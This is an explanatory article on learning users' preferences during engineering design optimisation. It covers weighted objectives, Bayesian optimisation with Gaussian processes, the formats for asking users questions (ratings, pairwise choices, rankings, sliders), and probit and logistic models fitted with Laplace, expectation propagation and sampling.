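# Learning what users want in engineering design optimisation

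## The design loop and why its objective is hard to write down

In design optimisation, a computer program searches for the best version of a product or the best settings for a machine. Engineers use it to shape brackets, tune robot controllers and choose alloys. The program needs a description of what it may change and a rule for scoring each result, and a person has to supply the rule. People can often recognise a good design when they see one, but a rule they write beforehand may rank designs quite differently from how they would. Some methods therefore learn the rule during the search. The system shows an engineer candidate designs and records the engineer's ratings, choices, edits or comments. It then fits a model of the engineer's preferences to these responses and uses the model to pick the next candidates.

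### The parts of a design problem

The *design loop* is the cycle of proposing a design, simulating or testing it, judging it and proposing another. The *design variables* are the quantities that the program may change, such as the thickness of a plate. The *outcomes* are a design's results in the simulation or test, such as its weight and how far it bends. *Constraints* are conditions that every acceptable design must meet, such as a limit on stress or a zone that must stay clear for a neighbouring part. The *objective* is the number that the program tries to maximise or minimise.

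*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example in which a cart on a rail has to keep a pole balanced upright while following sudden jumps in its target position. The controller has four adjustable gains, but the tutorial tunes only one, between −10 and −2. Each trial is a 30-second run. The objective is a cost averaged over the run that combines the state of the system, with a weight of 10 on each of its four components, and the control effort, with a weight of 1. The mechanics of the cart don't determine these weights. Stenger and colleagues call the cost function a design choice that should suit the task, so an engineer who automates the tuning of the gain still has to choose the weights by hand.

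The *user* is the person whose judgement the system tries to learn; many papers say "decision maker". A *utility function* gives a higher number to a design that the user prefers, and a *cost function* is a utility function with the sign reversed. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. Reverdy, Reddy and colleagues, in *Integrating a human designer's preferences in Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*, name two conditions for such a function to exist. The user must be able to compare any two designs, if only to call them equally good, and the answers must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers B to C and C to A must also prefer B to A. These conditions suffice for a finite list of designs. Over a continuous range of outcomes, the preferences must also be free of jumps. For example, a user who always takes the lighter part, however small the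 difference, and considers bending only to break ties has consistent preferences but no utility function.

The program doesn't have the user's utility function, so it optimises a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for what the user wants. Every objective in this field is a proxy, whether an engineer wrote it or a system learned it.

### Three brackets and one weight

Suppose an engineer has three brackets to choose from and scores them by

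cost = w × mass + (1 − w) × deflection,

with mass in kilograms, deflection (how far the bracket bends under its load) in millimetres, and a weight w between 0 and 1. The lowest cost wins.

| Bracket | Mass (kg) | Deflection (mm) | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 0.65 | Cost at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.305 | 1.26 |

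A weight of 0.5 selects B, 0.65 selects C and 0.8 selects A, even though the brackets and the physics are the same each time. All three are *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no available design improves on them in one outcome without being worse in another. A is the lightest, B bends least, and C bends less than A and is lighter than B. Choosing among them requires a preference between low mass and low deflection, which better simulation cannot provide.

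The weight sets an exchange rate between mass and deflection. The engineer accepts 1 mm of extra deflection to save a kilogram at w = 0.5, and 4 mm at w = 0.8. B has the lowest cost for any weight below 0.6, A for weights above about 0.71, and C only in between. Few people could say offhand whether their own weight is above or below 0.6. The effect of a given weight also depends on the units. If the engineer keeps w = 0.5 but enters deflection in centimetres, the costs of A, B and C become 0.60, 0.76 and 0.675, so A has the lowest cost instead of B.

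Some Pareto-optimal designs are not optimal at any weight. If C bent by 1.7 mm instead of 1.5, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but its weighted sum would exceed the average of A's and B's at every weight below 1, so at least one of them would score better. (At w = 1 only mass counts, and A wins.) An engineer who wanted C could not get it by adjusting w. Reverdy and colleagues raise a related objection to constant weights. A constant weight implies that a millimetre of deflection matters equally at every level of deflection, whereas a designer with a target value in mind cares much more about an outcome far from the target than about one close to it.

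### Why engineers get the objective wrong

Much of what engineers know is tacit. They can apply it to a design on the screen but cannot state it as a rule. In *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang interviewed six practising or student designers about generative design tools, which are programs that produce optimised shapes from stated goals, loads and limits. One designer rejected a result because a narrow neck in the part looked suspicious. Another was "skeptical that these were thick enough" and thickened some features by hand. Both had presumably given the program all the strength requirements they could think of. Expertise does not remove the problem, since in a robot study described later, experts' own cost function disagreed with their choices.

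Other qualities matter to the user but are not captured by any measurement. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt, 2018) gives the example of comfort in a driverless car. Passengers can tell which of two rides was smoother, but a formula for comfort is hard to write. Appearance is hard to formalise too. In *It's the Journey Not the Destination* (2020), a survey of engineers about genetic algorithms (search programs that produce new designs from good earlier ones), one participant mentioned aesthetic constraints, which nobody can model and which depend on the designer's experience. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) suggests this is because looks tend to emerge from many design decisions acting together, so the engineer has no single parameter to adjust.

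Appearance can still decide which design gets built. One of Saadi and Yang's interviewees passed over a design that would have saved a lot of weight because it looked badly made. Another said that aesthetics counted "non-officially", and presented the shape to clients and managers as simply the geometry that fitted the constraints. In cases like these, the written objective leaves out something the designer is aware of. The omission can even be an ordinary physical quantity. A third designer wanted more weight towards the outside of a part to raise its moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun), but the software had no input for this, so the designer moved the material by hand.

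Other criteria come to mind only when a design violates them. One interviewee looked back at an early run and noticed that it had left out some of the forces on the part: "oh, wait, we need those somewhere". Another went through 37 rounds of changing the inputs before the results were satisfactory. The interviews show how this happens but not how common it is, because they covered only six people, who were recruited through the researchers' networks and described their own work. The six described the same overall process despite working in different professions and using different software.

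Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 publications on driverless cars that learn by trial and error. A reward function is a utility function delivered step by step. Most of the functions failed the tests in the first three of the paper's eight checks, one of which is whether the function agrees with people when they clearly prefer one drive to another. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded a way of driving, such as keeping near the centre of the lane, as well as what the drive achieved. These were research prototypes, and the researchers may have taken less care than a manufacturer would. The check for missing attributes still applies directly to brackets, because a design can get arbitrarily worse on any outcome absent from the objective without lowering its score.

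An engineer who optimises for the wrong objective cannot detect the mistake from the optimised score. Yang and Wang (2026) show this in *Consequence-guided clarification* for topology optimisation, which decides where in a given region to put material. In their simplest example, two springs share a fixed amount of material under a load whose split between them is uncertain. The best design for any given split scores exactly 1, where lower is better, so the engineer sees a score of 1 whether or not the assumed split is right. But if the engineer assumes an even split, a parameter value of 0.5, and the true value is 0.2, the design's actual score is 3.29.

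Yang and Wang also rebuilt 36 published examples whose descriptions left details open, such as the exact position of a load. For each example, they listed the plausible complete versions and optimised them all. In 26 of the 36, the design made for the default version did not come within 5% of the best stiffness score found for at least one other version. Yang and Wang chose the versions themselves, so this count depends on what they considered plausible, and the open details concerned loads and supports more than taste. The result is still a useful warning, because loads and supports are the part of a design problem that engineers normally expect to state exactly.

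### Before, after or during the search

A user can supply preferences at three points. The usual way to do it before the search is with the weighted cost. The user fixes w, or sets a limit such as "no more than 1.6 mm", and the program returns one design. This takes little of the user's time and works well where the exchange rate is known, for instance where both outcomes have a price. Otherwise the user has to guess the rate before seeing what is achievable, and run the search again if the guess is wrong. Saadi and Yang's designer who went through 37 rounds was in effect stating preferences before each search.

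The user can also express preferences after the search, by picking from many designs that the program has computed. *EngiBench* (2025), a framework for research on machine learning in engineering design, treats a single best design, a Pareto-optimal set and a diverse set of near-optimal designs as possible forms of a solution. With a set to pick from, no one has to set weights, but the program spends computation on designs that the user would never have considered, and the set grows quickly as the number of outcomes rises. A Pareto-optimal set also accounts only for the outcomes that someone measured. A fourth bracket of 1.25 kg and 1.55 mm might look much better than the others, but C beats it on both numbers, so the program would discard it and the user would never see it.

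The third possibility is for the designer to answer questions during the search, as in most of the systems described in the following sections. *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (2025) argues for this approach in alloy design, where several material properties interact. It says that writing a value function for such a problem is usually impractical, because there is no systematic way to draw out preferences about the interactions, but that asking the designer which of two results is better is feasible. The designer can also revise earlier preferences as results come in. Interactive methods for several objectives, discussed later under trade-offs between measured outcomes, also ask questions during the search. Reverdy and colleagues try to minimise the number of questions because answering is tiring, and a system with only a few dozen answers to learn from has to choose its questions well.

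### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

Most of these systems choose their trials and questions with *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method for slow or expensive trials that uses a probability model to pick the next one. Frazier (2018) writes in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* that the method is best suited to continuous problems with up to about 20 design variables and a budget of at most a few hundred trials. Frazier's examples of why trials may be limited include that each takes hours, costs money, or requires asking a person who will tolerate only so many questions.

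The probability model is nearly always a *Gaussian process*, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for the score of every possible design, tried or not. It rests on the assumption that similar designs have similar scores. Take a bracket with thickness as its only design variable, and a test that gives each bracket a score. Before any test, the model puts every thickness at 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A function called the kernel sets how closely two designs' scores go together; here the correlation is r = exp(−d²), where d is the difference in thickness in millimetres. Now the engineer tests a 4 mm bracket and it scores 7. For any other thickness the rules of probability give

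estimate = 5 + r × (7 − 5), and variance = 2² × (1 − r²).

The uncertainty is the square root of the variance.

| Thickness | Estimate | Uncertainty | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 mm (tried) | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 exactly |
| 4.5 mm (untried) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 to 9.0 |
| 7.0 mm (untried) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |

The uncertainty is zero at the tried design because this example assumes the test has no noise. Half a millimetre away, the estimate is still close to the test result. At 7 mm the test has almost no effect, so the estimate and its uncertainty are about the same as before the test.

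With several tried designs, the same calculation uses matrices. If **y** lists the scores so far, m is the starting estimate, K holds the covariances between the tried designs and **k** holds those between the tried designs and the new one, then the estimate is m + **k**ᵀK⁻¹(**y** − m). The variance is the starting variance minus **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**. Another kernel, such as one in which correlation dies away over 5 mm instead of 1 mm, would give different estimates from the same test, and with few data the engineer may have little basis for choosing between the kernels.

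To pick the next trial, the program applies an *acquisition function*, a rule that scores how useful each possible trial would be. The most common is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. In the table, it is 0 for the 4 mm bracket, 0.31 for the 4.5 mm one and 0.17 for the 7 mm one, so the program would try 4.5 mm before 7 mm. Both of these designs have estimates below the best result so far, which is 7, but they score above zero because the estimates are uncertain and either design may turn out better. The full method starts with a few trials spread over the range. It then repeatedly fits the model, tests the design with the highest acquisition score and adds the result to the data. At the end it returns the best design tested, or the one with the highest estimate.

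Unlike a test rig, which returns a number, a user who says "I prefer C to A" gives an order but no scores, so the calculation in the table cannot use the answer directly. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* is the variant that learns from comparisons.

### Ask, model, choose, stop

A system that learns from its user during the search asks the user questions, models the user's utility from the answers, chooses what to show next, and eventually stops. PrefOpt, the open-source program that Dewancker and colleagues present, implements this cycle in a few lines of code. It finds two designs to compare, asks which one the user prefers (a tie is allowed), updates its model, and repeats for a preset number of rounds.

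The brackets are enough to run the cycle by hand. Suppose the user's judgement follows the weighted cost, with a weight that the user could not name. The model is the range of weights that fit the user's answers, which starts as 0 to 1. The system asks the user to choose between A and C, and the user picks C, so the weight must be below about 0.71. The system can now drop A, since C has beaten it, and show B and C. The user picks C again, so the weight must also be above 0.6.

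More questions could narrow the weight further, but C wins everywhere in the weight's current band, so there is no reason to continue. Real systems seldom get such a clear signal to stop. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial, describes the standard Bayesian optimisation cycle as running until it meets criteria fixed in advance, and in interactive work the user may declare the current design good enough. If the program could also create new brackets between B and A, the exact weight would matter again and more questions would be needed.

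## Asking the user: ratings, comparisons, rankings and sliders

Two choices were enough in the bracket example because it had only three designs and one unknown weight. Most searches cover far more designs, and users get tired of answering, so the form of each question matters. A system can ask for a score, a choice, a ranking or a slider position. Users can also comment in words or edit the design itself, and a later section covers both.

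### Ratings of a single design

The user sees one design and scores it, say from 1 to 10. Ratings are the easiest format to program because the system can treat each score like a noisy reading from a test rig, and the Gaussian process from the previous section needs almost no changes.

Ratings are harder for the user to give than comparisons. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, argue that people can score a design reliably only if they know what else is possible, and at the start of a search they usually don't. The user's scale may also drift during the session, or the first few designs may anchor it. Suppose a user who saw brackets A and C together would give A a 6 and C a 7. The system shows A first, and the user gives it a 6. Twenty brackets later, the user has seen some excellent ones and become two points stricter, so C gets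 a 5. The model now ranks A above C, although the user prefers C.

Ratings also stop being useful near the end of a search, when most candidates are good. Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*, expect people to give all of these the top score, so the optimiser can't tell which are better. A finer scale may not help, because Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, found that people who wanted to give more detail would rather say how an item made them feel than use more points on a scale.

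### Choosing from two or more designs

In a pairwise comparison, the user sees two designs and picks the better one. They don't need a rating scale or any knowledge of designs that are not on the screen. Drift in the user's standards also matters less, because they judge both designs at the same moment. An early system from 2007, by Eric Brochu and colleagues, showed the user the best design so far and the one with the highest expected improvement, and many later systems do something similar.

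Each comparison of two designs gives the system little information. "C is better than A" doesn't show whether C is slightly better or far better, or how either compares with other designs, so the user may have to answer many questions. A gallery gets more information from each answer by showing several designs at once. If the user picks the best of four, the system learns that the user prefers it to the other three, but not how the user would rank those three.

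Comparisons can also be unpleasant to make. Pommeranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Aloysius and others in which users accepted decision-support software less readily when it forced them to say which of two attributes, such as salary and holidays, mattered more. They also felt more conflicted, and thought the software took more effort to use and was less accurate. Choosing between two finished brackets involves the same kind of trade-off, but the user doesn't have to state it.

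### Rankings, and how much an answer can carry

In a strict ranking, the user puts all the designs on the screen in order, without ties. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and an answer with N equally likely possibilities carries log₂(N) bits. Four designs have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a strict ranking of four carries at most log₂(24), about 4.6 bits.

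| Question | Possible answers | Pairwise answers implied | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between 2 designs | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| The same, with "no difference" allowed | 3 | 1 | 1.6 bits |
| Choose the best of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 bits |
| Rate 1 design on a 5-point scale | 5 | 0 | 2.3 bits |
| Rank 4 designs, no ties | 24 | 6 | 4.6 bits |
| Rank 4 designs, ties allowed | 75 | 6 | 6.2 bits |

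These are upper limits. If the model already gives C a 90% chance of beating A, asking the user to compare them yields about 0.47 bits on average. A rating looks better than a pairwise comparison by this measure, but only if the user means the same thing by a score of 4 every time.

A ranking of four designs answers six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than six bits, because some of the answers follow from others. If the user puts C above B and B above A, C must also be above A. Six unrelated yes-or-no answers could form 64 patterns, but only 24 of them are rankings. The other 40 contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Separate questions can reveal circular preferences, which a later section covers, but a ranking can't express them.

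Errors in the six answers are also linked. If the user misreads the drawing of the worst bracket and ranks it first, that one slip makes three of the six answers wrong. If people get one comparison in ten wrong, three separate comparisons would all be wrong only about once in a thousand times. A model that counts the three answers as independent will therefore calculate that the bracket is almost certainly good, even though the real chance of a single slip is nearer one in ten.

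Ranking also takes more effort. Sorting four designs can take five comparisons even with the most efficient method, and the user has to make them mentally. But more effort doesn't always put people off. In the first of three experiments, Pommeranz and colleagues found that people liked the formats that took little effort. For formats that let people express more, however, the effort they reported did not predict how much they liked the format. In a later study, people still objected to extra effort when it seemed pointless.

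A ranking with distances also shows how far apart the designs are in the user's judgement. The user drags each design to a position on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", and can put two designs in the same place. If C and B are close together at the top and A is far below, the system can learn that the choice between C and B hardly matters. The positions are ratings, so they can drift from one screen to the next, but the user places all the designs within a screen by the same standard.

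### Sliders and zoomable grids

In all the formats above, the user judges designs the program has picked. A slider also lets the user search among designs. In Koyama and colleagues' sequential line search, the program draws a straight line through the space of design variables, from the best design so far to the one with the highest expected improvement. The user moves a slider along this line, watches the design change, and stops where it looks best.

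Suppose the best bracket so far has a 4 mm plate and a 10 mm rib, and the promising new one has a 6 mm plate and a 20 mm rib. If the user stops the slider 30% of the way from the first to the second, the chosen bracket has a 4.6 mm plate and a 13 mm rib. The program records that the user prefers this bracket to the ones at either end of the slider. The user has implicitly rejected every other position too, but when Koyama and colleagues added more of these points to the record, the search did not improve noticeably.

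People may feel uncomfortable choosing the end of a slider, so the program can extend the line by a quarter. It also starts the slider at a random position. To catch careless answers, it gives each person the same task twice, with the ends swapped the second time, and discards the answers if the two positions differ by more than a quarter of the slider's length. An engineering program could use the same check on its user.

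Koyama and colleagues compared the slider with choices from two and from four images. In simulations with 2, 6 and 20 design variables, the slider generally got closer to the best design in fewer rounds. It also did better in three runs per format with paid online workers, who adjusted a photo's colours to match a reference image. Each slider task took less than twice as long as a choice, and the search converged more than twice as fast. The slider may save less working time than this suggests, because the task times include reading the instructions, which adds the same amount to every format and so understates how much longer a slider task takes relative to a choice. The workers also had a known target, and the program took the median of several answers, but a single engineer would have no such target or additional answers.

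With many design variables, one line covers very little of the space. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) notes that a single slider typically needs many rounds in this case. The later system, Sequential Gallery, has the user search a plane instead of a line. The best design so far is at the centre of the plane, and the most promising new one is at a corner. The program chooses the plane's other direction to maximise the average expected improvement across the plane, and displays the plane as a grid of 25 images. The user clicks the best image, and the grid zooms in on a region around it with a quarter of the previous area. After four clicks, the program records that the user prefers the final choice to the centre and the four corners.

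In simulations with 5 to 20 design variables, Koyama and colleagues found that searching planes beat searching lines in every setting. Even randomly chosen planes did better than lines, so much of the gain came from showing more of the space at once. However, simulated users don't overlook images in a crowded grid, as real people might, and the test with real people was small and didn't compare planes with any other format. Five students and one researcher each edited two photos using 12 colour settings. They reached a result they liked after an average of 5.4 rounds, at about 15 seconds a round. These figures exclude one task in which a participant never pressed the "satisfied" button because the original photo already looked fine. The one self-described expert wanted to adjust the settings directly as well.

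Both methods need design variables that change continuously, so they can't be used to choose between two alloys or between three and four bolts. Both also need designs that people can judge by looking. Koyama and colleagues suggest mechanical design as a possible use where that condition is met, but a bracket's appearance is easier to judge by eye than its deflection. Both methods can also take a lot of computing, since every position the user can reach needs its own result. The slider program prepares a finite set of images in advance, which works for pictures. But if each position took an hour to simulate, a single question with 20 positions would take 20 hours of computing.

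### "No difference" and "I don't know"

Users sometimes can't pick the better of two designs, either because they think the two are about equally good ("no difference") or because they can't judge ("I don't know"). In the second case, one design may be much better than the other. An engineer could call two steel brackets equal after comparing them, but answer "I don't know" when comparing either with a third made of an unfamiliar alloy.

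"No difference" can be the most informative answer, and a program that discards ties loses that information. In the bracket example, the cost of A minus the cost of C is 0.5 − 0.7w, where w is the weight on mass. If the user calls two brackets equal when their costs differ by less than 0.02, then "no difference" between A and C means the weight is between 0.69 and 0.74, about 6% of its original range. Picking C would show only that the weight is below 0.69.

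An answer of "I don't know" doesn't narrow the estimate of the weight, but it shows that the question was poor. The system could show more test data or ask about another pair. If it discards the answer, its model stays the same, so it may well propose the same pair again.

Ties and "I don't know" answers are often discarded. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, list nine optimisers, of which one can use ties and none can use "I don't know". (PrefOpt, described earlier, also accepts ties.) In their own experiment, they offered both answers but dropped them before fitting the model to comparisons or rankings, because the optimiser could not use them and inventing an order would have added noise. The next section covers the statistics of ties.

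In their experiment's text task, described below, people who had to give a strict ranking ticked "I don't know" more often than people who could rank designs as equal. Some of them probably meant "no difference" and had no other way to say it. The middle of a rating slider is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean "average" or "no idea".

### Six interfaces compared

Ou and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of question formats described here. They wrote the paper in 2022 but did not publish it until 2026. They recruited 635 people online and analysed 360 of them, after excluding those who answered too fast, gave inconsistent personal details or failed other checks. Each person used one of six interfaces on one of two tasks, so every combination had 30 people. The interfaces were

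- a single rating;
- a choice between two, with ties allowed;
- several ratings side by side;
- a strict ranking;
- a ranking with ties;
- a ranking with ties and distances.

In the text task, the program tuned four settings of a language model that summarised news articles. In the image task, it tuned five colour settings of a photo. Each person worked on three articles or three photos. In the first four rounds, the program showed designs spread over the range of settings. From the fifth round, the optimiser chose the designs, and people could stop whenever they were satisfied. The program stopped them after 20 rounds.

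In both tasks, people who gave single ratings needed more rounds than people who compared pairs or rated several designs side by side, partly because a single rating shows only one design per round. Most differences in the number of rounds among the other five formats were not significant. Lists took longer per round than pairs. Ou and colleagues write that the time per design did not differ between pairs and rankings with ties, but their table shows a significant difference for images.

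The satisfaction results are mixed. The scores below, on a 0–100 scale, follow from the statistical model in their results table, which leaves out single ratings.

| Format | Text task | Image task |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 69.3 | 58.2 |
| Several ratings | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| Strict ranking | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| Ranking with ties | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Ranking with ties and distances | 64.7 | 60.1 |

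Ou and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with lists than with pairs. Their table supports this for images, where the ranking with ties scored significantly higher than the choice between two, but for text, pairs scored highest of all. Most of the other gaps are not significant, which doesn't show that the formats are equally good. With standard errors of almost 4 points, a gap has to reach about 7.5 points to count as significant.

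They recommend lists, preferably with distances, when the system can ask only a few questions, and pairs when quick decisions matter most. They advise against single ratings. Their main argument for distances is that they led to higher utility than any other format, whether measured by people's own ratings or by the optimiser's model. In the table, this is true only for images. For text, the utility learned by the model was higher with pairs than with distances. Learned utility is also a weak measure for comparing formats, because each person's model has its own scale. Clarity is a stronger argument for distances. In the image task, people felt that they had given clearer feedback with distances than with pairs, by about 14 points out of 100, although there was no such difference in the text task.

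The interfaces did not all use the same optimiser, so some of the comparisons are harder to interpret. Both rating formats used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, pairs used a method designed for comparisons, and the three rankings used an extension of that method. Ou and colleagues checked that each optimiser beat random search on four test functions, but this does not show that the optimisers perform equally well. The fairest comparisons are between interfaces that shared an optimiser. Among these, the single rating needed more rounds than several ratings in both tasks, while the strict ranking and the ranking with ties did not differ significantly in decision time, rounds or satisfaction.

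Neither task involved engineering, and most participants were not experts. Nearly 60% said they were novices at colour editing or had no experience of it. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the interface study, reports a later experiment in which people with more expertise interacted more and ended up less satisfied, while novices stopped sooner with results just as good. Engineers may therefore be harder to satisfy than these participants.

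Designs were also quick to produce in this study, since the language model wrote a summary in about a third of a second. In engineering, each new design may need a long simulation. Comparing one new design with the best so far takes one simulation and yields at most 1 bit. Strictly ranking three new designs and the best so far takes three simulations and yields at most 4.6 bits, or about 1.5 per simulation. The ranking still has the higher maximum per simulation, but the program has to choose all three new designs before it gets any feedback on the first.

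## Turning answers into a utility function

A user's answers rank designs, but an optimiser also has to predict how the user would judge designs they haven't seen. Most systems do this by assuming the user has a hidden utility for every design and judges it with some error. The system then works out which utilities would make the recorded answers likely.

### A hidden utility and noisy judgements

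Let f(A) be the user's utility for design A. In the standard model, the user perceives f(A) plus a random error when they look at A, and f(B) plus a separate error when they look at B. They pick whichever design seems better at that moment. If each error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two errors has standard deviation √2 σ, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)).

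Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two designs are equally good, the user picks A half the time. If A's utility is higher by √2 σ, they pick it 84% of the time, and if it is higher by 2√2 σ, they pick it 98% of the time. This is the *probit* model. Chu and Ghahramani proposed it for preferences in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), and *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) still uses it.

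Another assumption about the errors gives another curve. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, note that errors from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, lead to the *logistic* model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B))).

This is also known as the Bradley–Terry model. If A scores 1 higher than B, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88%. Reward models for language models commonly use the same formula. People compare two responses to a prompt, and a neural network learns to give the preferred response a higher score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes this as the standard formulation. It points out that ordinary training yields one best set of scores without the measure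 of uncertainty that a system needs to choose its own questions.

The probit and logistic curves nearly coincide once the utilities are rescaled to match, except when one design is far better. At a utility gap where the worse design would win about one in 740 comparisons under the probit model, it would win about one in 170 under the logistic model. A single misclick therefore disturbs a probit model more.

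The logistic model also extends easily to galleries. The chance that the user picks design A is e^f(A) divided by the sum of e^f over all the designs on the screen. For four equally good designs, this correctly gives 1/4. Treating the pick as three independent comparisons would give 1/8, the same kind of overcounting that affects rankings.

### One answer, worked by hand

Suppose the system has no information about A and B, and gives f(A) and f(B) independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference d = f(A) − f(B) then has mean 0 and variance 2. Setting σ² = 0.5 makes √2 σ equal to 1, so the user answers "A is better" with probability Φ(d).

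The user says A is better. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the density at each possible difference by the chance of this answer given that difference, then divides by the overall chance of the answer, which was 0.5.

| Difference d | Density before | Chance of "A is better" | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.104 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| −1 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.500 | 0.282 |
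| 1 | 0.220 | 0.841 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.977 | 0.203 |

The expected difference rises from 0 to (2/√3) × (0.399/0.5) = 0.92, where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0. Half of the change goes to each design, so the estimate becomes 0.46 for A and −0.46 for B. The standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.41 to 1.07.

The probability that the user gives the same answer next time is the average of Φ(d) over the updated distribution, which is 1/2 + arcsin(2/3)/π, or about 0.73. Putting the expected difference into the formula instead would give Φ(0.92) = 0.82, which is too high because it ignores the uncertainty about the difference that remains after one answer.

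### Spreading the answer to similar designs

Chu and Ghahramani's method puts a Gaussian process prior on f, so an answer about A and B also changes the estimates of f for designs similar to either one.

Suppose A is a 4 mm plate and B is a 7 mm plate, and the correlation between two thicknesses is exp(−d²) as before, where d is now the gap in millimetres. The correlation between A and B is about 0.0001, so the worked update still applies. For any other plate, the estimated utility is 0.46 × (r₄ − r₇), where r₄ and r₇ are that plate's correlations with the 4 mm and 7 mm plates.

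| Thickness | Estimated utility | Uncertainty | Chance of beating the 7 mm plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 mm (shown) | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 4.5 mm | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 5.5 mm | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 7.0 mm (shown) | −0.46 | 0.89 | – |
| 10.0 mm | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The user has never seen a 4.5 mm plate, but the system now gives it a 70% chance of being preferred to the 7 mm one. The 10 mm plate is too different to gain anything directly, so its chance rises only because the 7 mm plate lost. The uncertainty about the two plates the user saw has fallen only from 1 to 0.89, whereas a noise-free measurement would have reduced it to zero. Menn and colleagues cite this remaining uncertainty as a reason preferential Bayesian optimisation needs its own acquisition functions, which the next section covers.

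When the user gives more answers, the system multiplies the prior by the probability of each one. Chu and Ghahramani search for the kernel width and noise σ that make the whole set of answers most probable. They advise starting the search from several points, since it can end at poor values. The time taken by the slowest step in their calculation grows with the cube of the number of distinct designs, so doubling that number makes the step take about eight times as long. The number of comparisons doesn't affect this growth, so asking again about designs already shown adds little computing time.

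This growth matters for very long sessions. In a simulated test with 10 design variables, Cercola and colleagues found that a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 questions, while their neural network handled all 4,000. An engineer who answers a few dozen questions won't come near that limit.

### Laplace, sampling and the exact answer

In the worked example, the prior was a symmetric bell curve. The answer almost rules out a large lead for B but hardly counts against a large lead for A, so the updated distribution is lopsided. It is therefore not Gaussian, and the simple matrix formulas for measured scores no longer apply.

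The *Laplace approximation*, which Chu and Ghahramani used, finds the most probable utilities and fits a Gaussian around them, using the curvature at the peak to set its width. The peak is easy to find because the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. *Expectation propagation* is designed to match the mean and variance of the true distribution, which it does exactly when there is only one answer. With more answers, it adjusts the approximation for one answer at a time.

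| Method, after one answer | Expected difference | Standard deviation | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.732 |
| Laplace | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.703 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.735 |

The Laplace estimate is too low because it uses the peak of a lopsided curve, which isn't at the mean. The error is modest here but can be larger. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) fitted a one-variable function from seven comparisons and found that Laplace heavily underestimated the utility of a point near the true best. After two search rounds, the exact method selected a point close to the best, while Laplace selected one at the edge of the range.

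Benavoli and colleagues also proved that the exact distribution is a *skew Gaussian process*, a family that includes ordinary Gaussian processes but also allows lopsided curves. Their formula contains the probability that many correlated normal variables, one for each answer, all fall within given limits. This probability has no simple expression, so programs estimate it by sampling, in effect drawing many possible utility functions that fit the answers and averaging over them. In the worked example, averaging 2,000 independent draws would typically put the expected difference within about 0.02 of the true value.

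Utility functions that fit every answer are hard to sample. Drawing functions at random and discarding any that contradict an answer keeps half the draws after one answer, but only about one in a million after 20 unrelated answers. Benavoli and colleagues used a sampler that discards nothing. On six test functions, with 100 comparisons per run, their method found better designs than the Laplace approximation and took less computing time.

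Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, agree that Laplace is fast but inaccurate. They are less optimistic about the speed of sampling, which they find can become a bottleneck, even though their own sampler, which updates one variable at a time, is about three times as fast as the earlier one. They also find that expectation propagation estimates means well but is poor at estimating the chance that one design beats another. For yes-or-no data about single items, however, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, found expectation propagation better than Laplace.

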